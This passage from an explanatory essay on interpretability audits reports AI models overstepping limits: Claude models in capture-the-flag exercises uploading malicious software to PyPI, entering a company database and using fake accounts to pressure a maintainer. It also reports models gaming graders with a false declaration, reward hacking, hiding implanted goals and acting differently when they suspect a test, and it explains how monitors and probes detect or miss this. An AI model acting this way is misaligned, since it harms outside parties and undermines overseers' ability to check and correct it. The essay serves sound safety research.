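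Fraser-Taliente and colleagues draw two worrying conclusions from this. First, the successful SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated search engine. If documents about the Oxford paper are among the passages that most activate a feature, an auditor can learn about the paper just by reading them. Second, an SAE may miss any concept that rarely appears in its training data or that the target model worked out by combining many documents, and a dangerous goal could easily be such a concept.

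They therefore repeated the audit with an SAE and an NLA that they had trained only on general data. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no information about the original experiment. They varied which tools it had and which parts of the training data it could search. Its task was to find the root cause of the target's odd behaviours and to list as many of them as it could.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data found the root cause in 12–15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for single biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias, the idea that connects them.

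A 12% success rate would be more useful than it looks if an investigator could run the audit many times. If the runs were independent, ten of them would include at least one success about 72% of the time, compared with at most 26% if each run had a 3% chance. The investigator would still have to recognise the right report among ten, most of which would disagree with it.

NLAs helped less when the auditor could search the training data. Adding an NLA improved the auditor's success rate when it could search all of the data, but not when it could search only the data from the first stage. There, a search for "reward model" or something similar led it to the Oxford documents almost immediately. Auditors did better with the first-stage data alone than with the full data because, when given all of it, they assumed that a flaw like this must come from the later stages and looked mainly there.

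### Where the NLA found the goal

The NLA that succeeded reads a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for reward-model bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried it on nine prompts, ranging from "What is your hidden goal?" to a request for an omelette recipe. They read its explanation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The explanations mentioned reward-model bias more often as the NLA's training progressed, apart from an unexplained spike about halfway through. Some also named the Oxford study.

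The output of an NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned specific biases but never mentioned reward models. One would expect this order, from general to specific, if the network first represents a general aim and then computes what that aim requires in a particular answer. The same order would also appear if the network recognised the general subject first and the aim had no influence on the answer.

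The verbaliser, the part of the NLA that writes the explanations, started as a copy of the target. Its training data didn't include the Oxford documents, but its weights already contained what the target had learned from them. So when an explanation names the study, the name could come from the activation or from the verbaliser's own weights. Either source is enough for an auditor who wants to know what the target has learned, but the uncertainty is more serious for someone who wants to know what the target was representing at that moment.

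### Knowing about a goal and having it

An auditor's report counted as a success only if it established that the target had learned about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. It could do this by naming the Oxford study, finding the training documents, or showing that the target's internals represented a behaviour as a case of reward-model bias. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading rules until an automated grader agreed with them.

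These rules test for knowledge of the biases, which a model can have without the goal of exploiting them. A model that had gone through only the first stage of training would have read about the same study without being trained to exploit anything, and an NLA applied to it might well mention the study. Similarly, someone who works on reward models can know their biases well without wanting to exploit them.

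The successful reports contained somewhat better evidence than that. In a typical case, the auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's explanations during that answer described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. If the explanations were accurate, the model connected its behaviour with the biases while it was answering. But this wouldn't show that the connection caused the behaviour.

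An intervention could help to separate the two. If suppressing one variable stopped the chocolate, the requests for tips and the odd code at once, while the model could still describe the Oxford study, that would be good evidence that a shared goal was producing the behaviours. The edit that changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, and made Claude Opus 4.6 choose odd numbers more often, was a small test of this type. The rules of the audit didn't require an intervention. We can be confident that the winning reports were right about the goal because the researchers put it there, but the same evidence from an ordinary model would not settle the question.

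Evidence of concealment has a similar limitation. An independent researcher's note, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, compares answers in which the released version of this model hides its behaviour with answers in which it confesses. The features that distinguish them are partly a product of the special training and partly existing language patterns that the training strengthened. Some may therefore respond to the wording of an evasive answer, which would make them useful for spotting evasion but much less useful for finding out what the model is hiding.

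Anthropic reported in 2024 that simple probes could detect when "sleeper agents", models trained to behave dangerously only in certain circumstances, were about to do so. Such a probe could let a developer stop the model in time, but it would not identify the model's goal or show whether it had one.

### Bad advice and a toxic persona

One group of experiments comes closer to the original problem of inner alignment, because the model develops a flaw that nobody trained it to have. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

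In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect with other kinds of bad advice. For each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They trained a separate copy of the model on each set of answers and tested the copies on 44 unrelated prompts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Every set of wrong answers caused some misalignment, and none of the sets of correct answers did. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than obviously wrong ones.

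Reinforcement learning produced the effect too. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers in one area, and it became misaligned more broadly. The reward is only a number, so it can't have contained a description of a villain for the model to copy. The researchers suggest that the training draws on something the model had already learned.

To find out what, they compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, using an SAE with 2.1 million features. For each feature *i*, they calculated the change in its average strength on the test prompts:

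Δᵢ = (average of *f*ᵢ after fine-tuning) − (average of *f*ᵢ before)

The researchers kept the 1,000 features that had increased most and steered the original model with each of them. They selected the ten that produced the most misalignment without making the model incoherent. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction with the same ten features reduced misalignment.

The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts for a model to play a character who ignores the model's rules. It ranked only tenth by the size of its increase, and another selected feature ranked 573rd. The features that change most in training are not always the ones that most affect behaviour, so there is good reason to test each one by steering.

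Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns many characters from its original training text, including villains. A villain is likely to give bad advice about cars, so fine-tuning on such advice would strengthen the villain character and make the model show the villain's other behaviour too. The reasoning models provide some independent support, because their written reasoning sometimes mentioned having a "bad boy" persona.

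Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later tested this explanation on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* and found similar features. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones back to nearly normal. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

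A feature that researchers find by comparing a model before and after it becomes misaligned might describe the change without contributing to it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead extracts persona directions before any fine-tuning and compares the effects of intervening on them with the effects of intervening on random directions. Extracting the directions beforehand makes this stronger evidence that the persona contributes to the misalignment.

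The causal evidence here is much better than in the reward-model audit, but it is evidence for a character rather than a particular goal, since a villainous character could have many different goals or none. The features also control different parts of the bad behaviour. Steering towards the toxic persona made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase its factual errors, while steering towards a sarcasm feature did increase them. Wang and colleagues say their understanding of how the features produce behaviour is still limited.

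### An early warning

The toxic persona feature can reveal a problem before ordinary tests do. Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of good and bad answers. Misaligned behaviour appeared in their tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature's activation had already risen substantially when only 5% of the answers were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

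This is one of the clearest practical successes for a human-meaningful variable, because the internal measurement provided information that the main behavioural test missed. Further training on only about 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well.

However, Wang and colleagues knew which behaviour they were trying to explain and had prompts that reliably produced it. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without those prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, so someone reading the list might have noticed them. But to show which features caused the misalignment, the researchers needed a test that measured it. They call this a relatively straightforward audit because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow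 and the flaw was conspicuous.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A method may work on one model organism only because of how that model was made. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 model organisms from the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user, another favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third gives Anthropic employees only positive feedback.

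The researchers taught each of 14 behaviours in two ways, through example conversations and through documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a milder or a stricter version of that training. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, teaching method and strictness.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor could always talk to the target, and the table shows the effect of adding one more tool.

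| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Varied passages of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Varied conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Varied first words for the target's own answer | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second language model to write many varied prompts, and none of them uses the target model's internals. The tools worked best on models trained on documents, probably because such models tend to reproduce those documents when they continue plain text.

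Tools that read or change activations were less successful. On the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received the milder secrecy training, five such tools averaged a success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations and received the same secrecy training. On models that received the stricter training, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points, whether the models had learned from documents or from conversations.

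In one case an SAE helped the auditor a lot, but two of the tools that only vary the prompts helped more. The model was one of those that are sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. The auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, in 8 with an SAE, and in 15 with each of the two prompting tools. When using the SAE, the auditor got ideas for what to ask from its features for regulation and criticism of government.

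Extra information could make an auditor worse, partly because steering towards honesty often made the target confess to flaws it didn't have, and the auditor spent its time on those. Auditors also failed to use good evidence. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The SAE found features for the format of programming competitions, which was a strong hint, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and think it may narrow as auditors become more capable.

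In Anthropic's work on reading single neurons, neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. As in most of the AuditBench cases, the auditor found out what a model does rather than its motive. A few of AuditBench's 14 flaws do involve a motive. For example, one model is supposed to secretly want its users to become attached to it. But an auditor can describe how that model steers conversations towards emotional subjects without showing that anything inside it represents attachment as an aim.

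All 56 models have something to find, so the success rates don't show how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models. A person working with an automated auditor examined five models using Anthropic's pre-release methods. They correctly identified the three trained to sabotage the company and didn't flag the two benign ones. Random guessing would label all five correctly one time in 32, on average. However, the saboteurs weren't trained to conceal themselves, which made the test easier.

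### Whether implanted goals are too easy to find

The main objection to all this evidence is that fine-tuning on a narrow subject may leave marks that a naturally acquired goal would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found such marks in 33 model organisms built from seven language models (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025).

Their method needs a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

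δ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

Although the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, δ contained information about what the model had been trained on. Minder and colleagues translated δ into words and also added it to the model's activations as a steering vector. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", and the steered model brought up baking when they asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

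They gave this information to an auditor based on GPT-5, which could then send the models five prompts. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the model organisms. With the information from δ but no prompts, the auditor still identified the subject for 82%. An auditor without this information did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues think the models had overfitted. The examples in a narrow dataset all have something in common, so a model can reduce its training error by always representing that common element, whatever the text is about. To test this, they replaced the activations along δ with those of the original model. Predictions of the fine-tuning data became worse, as they expected. Predictions of ordinary text improved in two of the three models they tested, so in those two the trace had been worsening predictions outside the fine-tuning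 data.

They found almost no such traces after the broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant, so a goal that a model picked up gradually during broad training might be much harder to find than one that researchers implanted through narrow training. The auditor could still identify the narrow subject when they compared a narrowly trained chat model with the version from before its chat training, so that δ included the effects of both chat training and narrow training.

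The traces are usually evidence of what the training data was about, which is even weaker evidence of a goal than knowledge is. A model that has read about cakes could have traces of "cake" whatever its goal. One of the 33 models, however, had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, using data from an earlier study of how models pass on preferences. The auditor still discovered this preference from δ. Because the data never mentioned cats, the trace must reflect something the model had acquired and not just the words it had read. Even so, a strong association with cats could produce both the trace and the stated preference without any goal that concerns cats.

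There are several replies to the objection that implanted goals may be unusually easy to find, but none fully answers it. The reward-model audit succeeded in at most 15% of runs without the training data, so an implanted goal isn't always easy to find. A method's failure on a model organism can also be informative. In the same audit, the SAE found the chocolate but not the reason for it. If a tool can't find a goal that may be unusually conspicuous, people have little reason to rely on it to find a less conspicuous one.

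Another response is to improve the test models. Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces that fine-tuning leaves. They recommend this for model organisms, as long as the model still learns what it is meant to, since in some of their experiments it learned the false facts less well. They remain optimistic about model organisms in general. Sheshadri and colleagues varied their training methods partly in response to these findings. Average success across all their tools fell from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. They acknowledge that even the hardest models are narrowly trained, and that they don't know which group most resembles a future model with a real problem.

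A different defence of the persona experiments is that the model may have learned its features for villainous characters from ordinary text, before fine-tuning. If so, the features aren't artefacts of the fine-tuning, even though Wang and colleagues agree that its narrowness made them easier to find. A model that became misaligned in a less artificial way might use the same features. This is plausible for flaws that resemble a familiar kind of character, but less so for a goal that no character in the training text has had.

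Researchers have also tried the tools on behaviour that nobody implanted. In a project from the Anthropic Fellows Program, an automated pipeline called CHIVE searched for unexpected behaviour in language models and tested explanations by editing the prompts. The researchers then asked other auditors to predict the results of those edits. Auditors with tools that read activations did no better than auditors who only read the conversation. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden goal, and the conversation may have contained most of the relevant information. But one would also expect this kind of result if tests on model organisms had made the tools look better than they are.

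## Internal evidence about misbehaviour in released models

When a released model misbehaves, investigators have no known answer to check an explanation against. They can treat the explanation as a hypothesis and look for evidence that doesn't depend on the tool that produced it.

The Russian replies from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 are the best example. Explanations from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect the training data, where they found half-translated examples that anyone can inspect. They are a very plausible cause, but only retraining the model without them would test this directly.

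### A tool result that the model ignored

Other cases from the same audit are less well confirmed. Automated tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising tool results. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The transcript alone doesn't show whether it misread the result, silently corrected it or meant to deceive the user.

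The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model noticed the discrepancy as it wrote and had not planned to deceive anyone.

They checked the first part of this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model processed the problem, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's 92. This is good evidence about where the number came from. The evidence that the model had no plan to deceive is weaker, because it relies on the absence of such a plan from the NLA's output, which can be incomplete.

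The audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a clearer falsehood. The model had to complete a programming task without using macros, but it used one and added a variable to its script declaring that it hadn't. The NLA's explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work, but the model's written output contained no such reasoning. Anyone who read the script could have found the false declaration, so the NLA added only a possible motive. Editing "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation had changed Opus 4.6's choice of numbers, so beliefs about grading can affect what a model does. But that experiment used a different model and an artificial prompt, so it doesn't confirm the motive here.

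### Measuring suspicion of a test

If a model behaves well only when it suspects that it is being tested, it will pass every test it recognises. As in CoinRun, two different rules produce the same behaviour in every situation researchers have examined. Researchers would therefore like to know when a model suspects a test, even if its output doesn't mention it.

In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA explanation read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

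Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured evaluation awareness by taking 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generating an NLA explanation for each token. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if a grading model found signs of it in any of the 50 explanations. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

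They applied the measure to seven alignment tests, nine capability tests and, for comparison, real use. The table combines some of their results with figures from Anthropic's summary of the work.

| Transcripts | Share with NLA-measured awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal coding sessions | 4% |
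| Real use of claude.ai | below 1% |

The researchers put the noise level at about 4%. The measure was above 5% on 10 of the 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said it was being tested.

The 4% comes from only 2 of 50 transcripts, so the true rate could easily be below 1% or above 10%, and a score just over 5% means little. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the method can mistake a discussion of tests for a belief that a test is under way. But such mistakes are unlikely to explain results as high as 16% and 26%.

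Nobody can observe the model's belief, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect it and checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. In one check, they compared tests with real use. In another, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. The rewritten prompts also look less like exams, so an NLA that merely reacted to exam-like text would give similar results.

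The researchers also steered the model with a vector, computed as the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement. Measured awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried when they added the vector, and fell when they subtracted it. This check is partly circular, because they added the vector at every layer, including the one that the NLA reads. If the NLA describes the vector correctly, it can read a representation of being tested, but this doesn't show that the model had such a representation before the researchers added one.

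On three other sets of tests, subtracting the vector also made the model write less often about being tested. This result is more informative because it shows that the vector affects something the model itself uses, not just the NLA's description.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure is relative and not calibrated. A score of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. A small calculation shows why. Suppose 0.35% of a model's tokens produce an explanation that mentions a test, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of 50 tokens does so is

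1 − (1 − 0.0035)⁵⁰ ≈ 16%

For the same model, the score would be about 3% with 10 tokens per transcript and about 83% with 500. The scores are useful for comparing tests that researchers sampled in the same way.

The measure can also miss awareness that the model puts in writing. In the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But the NLA's explanations didn't mention a test even for tokens right next to the written suspicion. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model believes a scenario is real.

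A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether it was being tested. However, the question may prompt the model to combine clues it hadn't combined earlier, and a deceptive model could lie. The researchers think an NLA is less prone to both problems, because it takes in only one activation at a time and is rewarded in training for describing what that activation contains. They think linear probes might also work.

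To show that the model behaved well because it was suspicious, researchers would have to remove the suspicion and see whether the behaviour got worse, since even a perfect measure of suspicion wouldn't establish the cause.

### Probes for reward hacking

NLAs are too slow to check every step of a training run, but probes need much less compute. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended, for example by stealing an answer key or manipulating the grader. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

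The researchers took the difference between the average activations on two groups of simple, artificial code examples and used it as a direction for reward hacking. To interpret this direction, they looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described a network that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, and cheated by hiding the information it would need later.

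These texts suggest that the direction represents something more general than a trick in code. They are not strong evidence by themselves, because annotators also saw patterns in most random directions in BERT when they read the top sentences for each. Success on new kinds of cheating is better evidence. Goodfire reports that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by language models that read the written reasoning.

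Goodfire studied three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for AI agents. It found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. Reward hacking here is a broad category that includes copying a solution from memory when the instructions say to solve the problem, which is much less alarming than breaking into another company's systems.

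Such a high rate also makes a monitor look good. For example, a hypothetical probe might catch 90% of reward hacking and raise a false alarm on 5% of honest attempts.

| Share of attempts with reward hacking | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 75% | 98% |
| 1% | 15% |

Developers could use this probe as it is to find broken training tasks, where most attempts involve cheating. Finding rare and serious misconduct among millions of ordinary conversations would require far fewer false alarms. Goodfire mainly proposes the first kind of use, in which developers could pause a training run when the probes detect hacking, or find and repair the tasks that encourage it.

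The claim that models "know" they are cheating is stronger than these uses require. The probes show that a direction associated with cheating is active while the model cheats. That direction might also be active when a model considers a shortcut and rejects it, and its activity alone doesn't show that it influences the choice.

Misbehaviour in a released model also may not be a failure of inner alignment. A model that cheats on its tests may have learned exactly what its training rewarded, which would be a failure of outer alignment. A probe for reward hacking can detect the behaviour without showing which kind of failure produced it.

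### Attacks on real systems

The most serious cases investigators have studied with these tools are attacks by Claude models on real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, all from "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a secret. Two involved unreleased models (an internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6). According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to it.

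The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. The model's written reasoning repeatedly referred to its surroundings as a simulation.

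In July 2026 Anthropic said that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements.

Most of the evidence that changed its view came from experiments that don't require access to activations. Researchers showed each tool output from the incident, without context, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise signs that the systems were real, but interpreted them differently during the task.

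The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on the plan to upload the software, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, the figure had fallen to about 15%. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers said its answer would be a private note (27%, compared with 13%).

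Researchers edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of unsanctioned actions stayed at about 45%. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet did stop the model from uploading the software by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it then looked for a simulated place to upload it.

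### What the internal evidence added

Anthropic's researchers then used NLAs to look for doubts that the model hadn't written down. In 234 actions, the model explicitly referred to its environment as simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA's explanations described the environment as real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, while the NLA's explanation described a real one that had just loaded.

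They also used a simpler tool called the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences.

Both results are consistent with the model having unexpressed doubts, but the second difference is small. To interpret the 19%, we would also want to know how often an NLA outputs "real" when a model is working in an actual simulation, because NLAs produce false details.

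Answers to follow-up questions gave a similar hint. Among 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless and its environment simulated, 103 (4%) had NLA explanations that repeatedly described the model as rationalising. One explanation described it as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the NLA may simply have been describing the text, since the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation.

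The researchers compared two groups of answers from the internal research model, which had broken into third-party systems. In 210 answers, the model wrote that it would not proceed against a real target but then continued with its task. The researchers found a consistent sign of rationalisation in 10 of these, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This makes it less likely that the NLA produces descriptions of rationalisation at random. It doesn't rule out the innocent reading, though, because an answer in which the model stops contains no argument for continuing.

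Anthropic considers the internal results inconclusive on their own and thinks they only weakly suggest that the model's statements differed from its internal state. It places more trust in written reasoning and follow-up answers, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That seems fair, because even without the activations, the investigation would have shown that the model interpreted evidence with a strong bias and that stronger evidence of realism hardly affected its actions.

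A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's language-model monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's reasoning had led it to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the prompts, tool calls and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. A monitor that read NLA explanations might have the same problem, since an accurate description of what a model believes can repeat the model's justifications for its actions.

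### When a belief matters less than it seems

Mythos 5 carried out another attack in July 2026, during tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 test runs. In August, AISI's researchers were still unsure when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

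Behavioural experiments made this question less important, though it seems suited to interpretability. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model frequently attacked even when, asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. If so, a sincere belief that everyone involved was simulated can't fully explain the attacks. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model states in its reasoning that it is in a simulation.

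Newer Claude models behaved better in this kind of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, which could be better training or greater awareness of being tested. A reliable internal measure of awareness would be valuable here. The NLA measure was designed for comparisons, but it would be hard to use for this one because each model needs its own NLA, and a difference in scores could come from the NLAs rather than the models.

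### The search for a cause

Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning in the PyPI incident. Classifiers flagged mild forms of it in roughly 2–4% of reinforcement learning episodes for recent models. Most often, the model noticed a rule and then argued that the tests wouldn't check it. The rate didn't increase during training, which suggests that training wasn't rewarding the habit directly.

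In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model called reckless or dishonest behaviour acceptable on the grounds that it was operating in a simulation. These episodes were concentrated in tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, and flaws in some of these tasks made the intended solution unavailable. The pattern resembles the incident, in which the model also faced an obstacle and concluded that nothing around it was real. However, Anthropic could not establish that these training episodes caused the incident, and it reported no single root cause.

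The contrast with the Russian replies may arise because the two faults differ in kind. Answering in the wrong language is a narrow, peculiar habit, so researchers could recognise the matching training examples on sight. Biased reasoning is a general tendency that many different tasks could each strengthen a little, so even a correct description of it in a model's activations might not lead researchers to a particular set of examples.

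These cases also don't reveal how many causes investigators have missed. Researchers looked into the Russian replies because something was obviously wrong. A fault that produced plausible answers in English might never have prompted an investigation. Anthropic did search about 481 million transcripts for further incidents, but it started from signs of internet access, so it could find only misconduct that involved such access. Its auditing before the release of Mythos 5 had not revealed misalignment this severe.

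### Whether there was a goal to find

Anthropic found no evidence that the models in the four incidents had goals beyond their assigned tasks. Some of its experiments suggest that what the models pursued depended heavily on recent context. Researchers inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, then varied how many turns the model took after reading it.

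| Turns between the reminder and the next action | Share of replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model obeyed the instruction right after reading it, but a few turns of its own activity were often enough to override the instruction, an effect Anthropic describes as momentum.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. It already accepted that the company was real, so further proof made no difference. But a banner stating that the model had no permission to access the system reduced the rate of action against the target from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading pages or data. An explicit prohibition from the user reduced the rate to zero.

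These results don't fit well with a fixed aim of attacking real systems. They could equally fit a stable aim of completing whatever task the model has, together with a weaker tendency to respect limits, or a collection of habits that each context triggers to a different degree. NLA explanations that mention "rationalising" can't distinguish between these, because the model could be rationalising to serve an aim or simply continuing a pattern in the text. To find a learned objective, researchers would need to identify a variable that stays the same across tasks and show that changing it changes what the model tries to achieve in all of them. None of the incident investigations identified such a variable.

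### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

Lindsey lists these investigations among the reasons why Anthropic's interpretability team moved towards immediate safety work. The team now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

Lindsey also gives evidence that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

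In September, Anthropic's investigators relied most on written reasoning and the model's answers to questions, and used NLAs for support. If models write down less of their reasoning, investigators will have to depend more on internal tools such as NLAs, in which they now have less confidence. They will also lose one of the main ways to check those tools, so it makes sense to test the tools on current models, whose written reasoning is still often informative.
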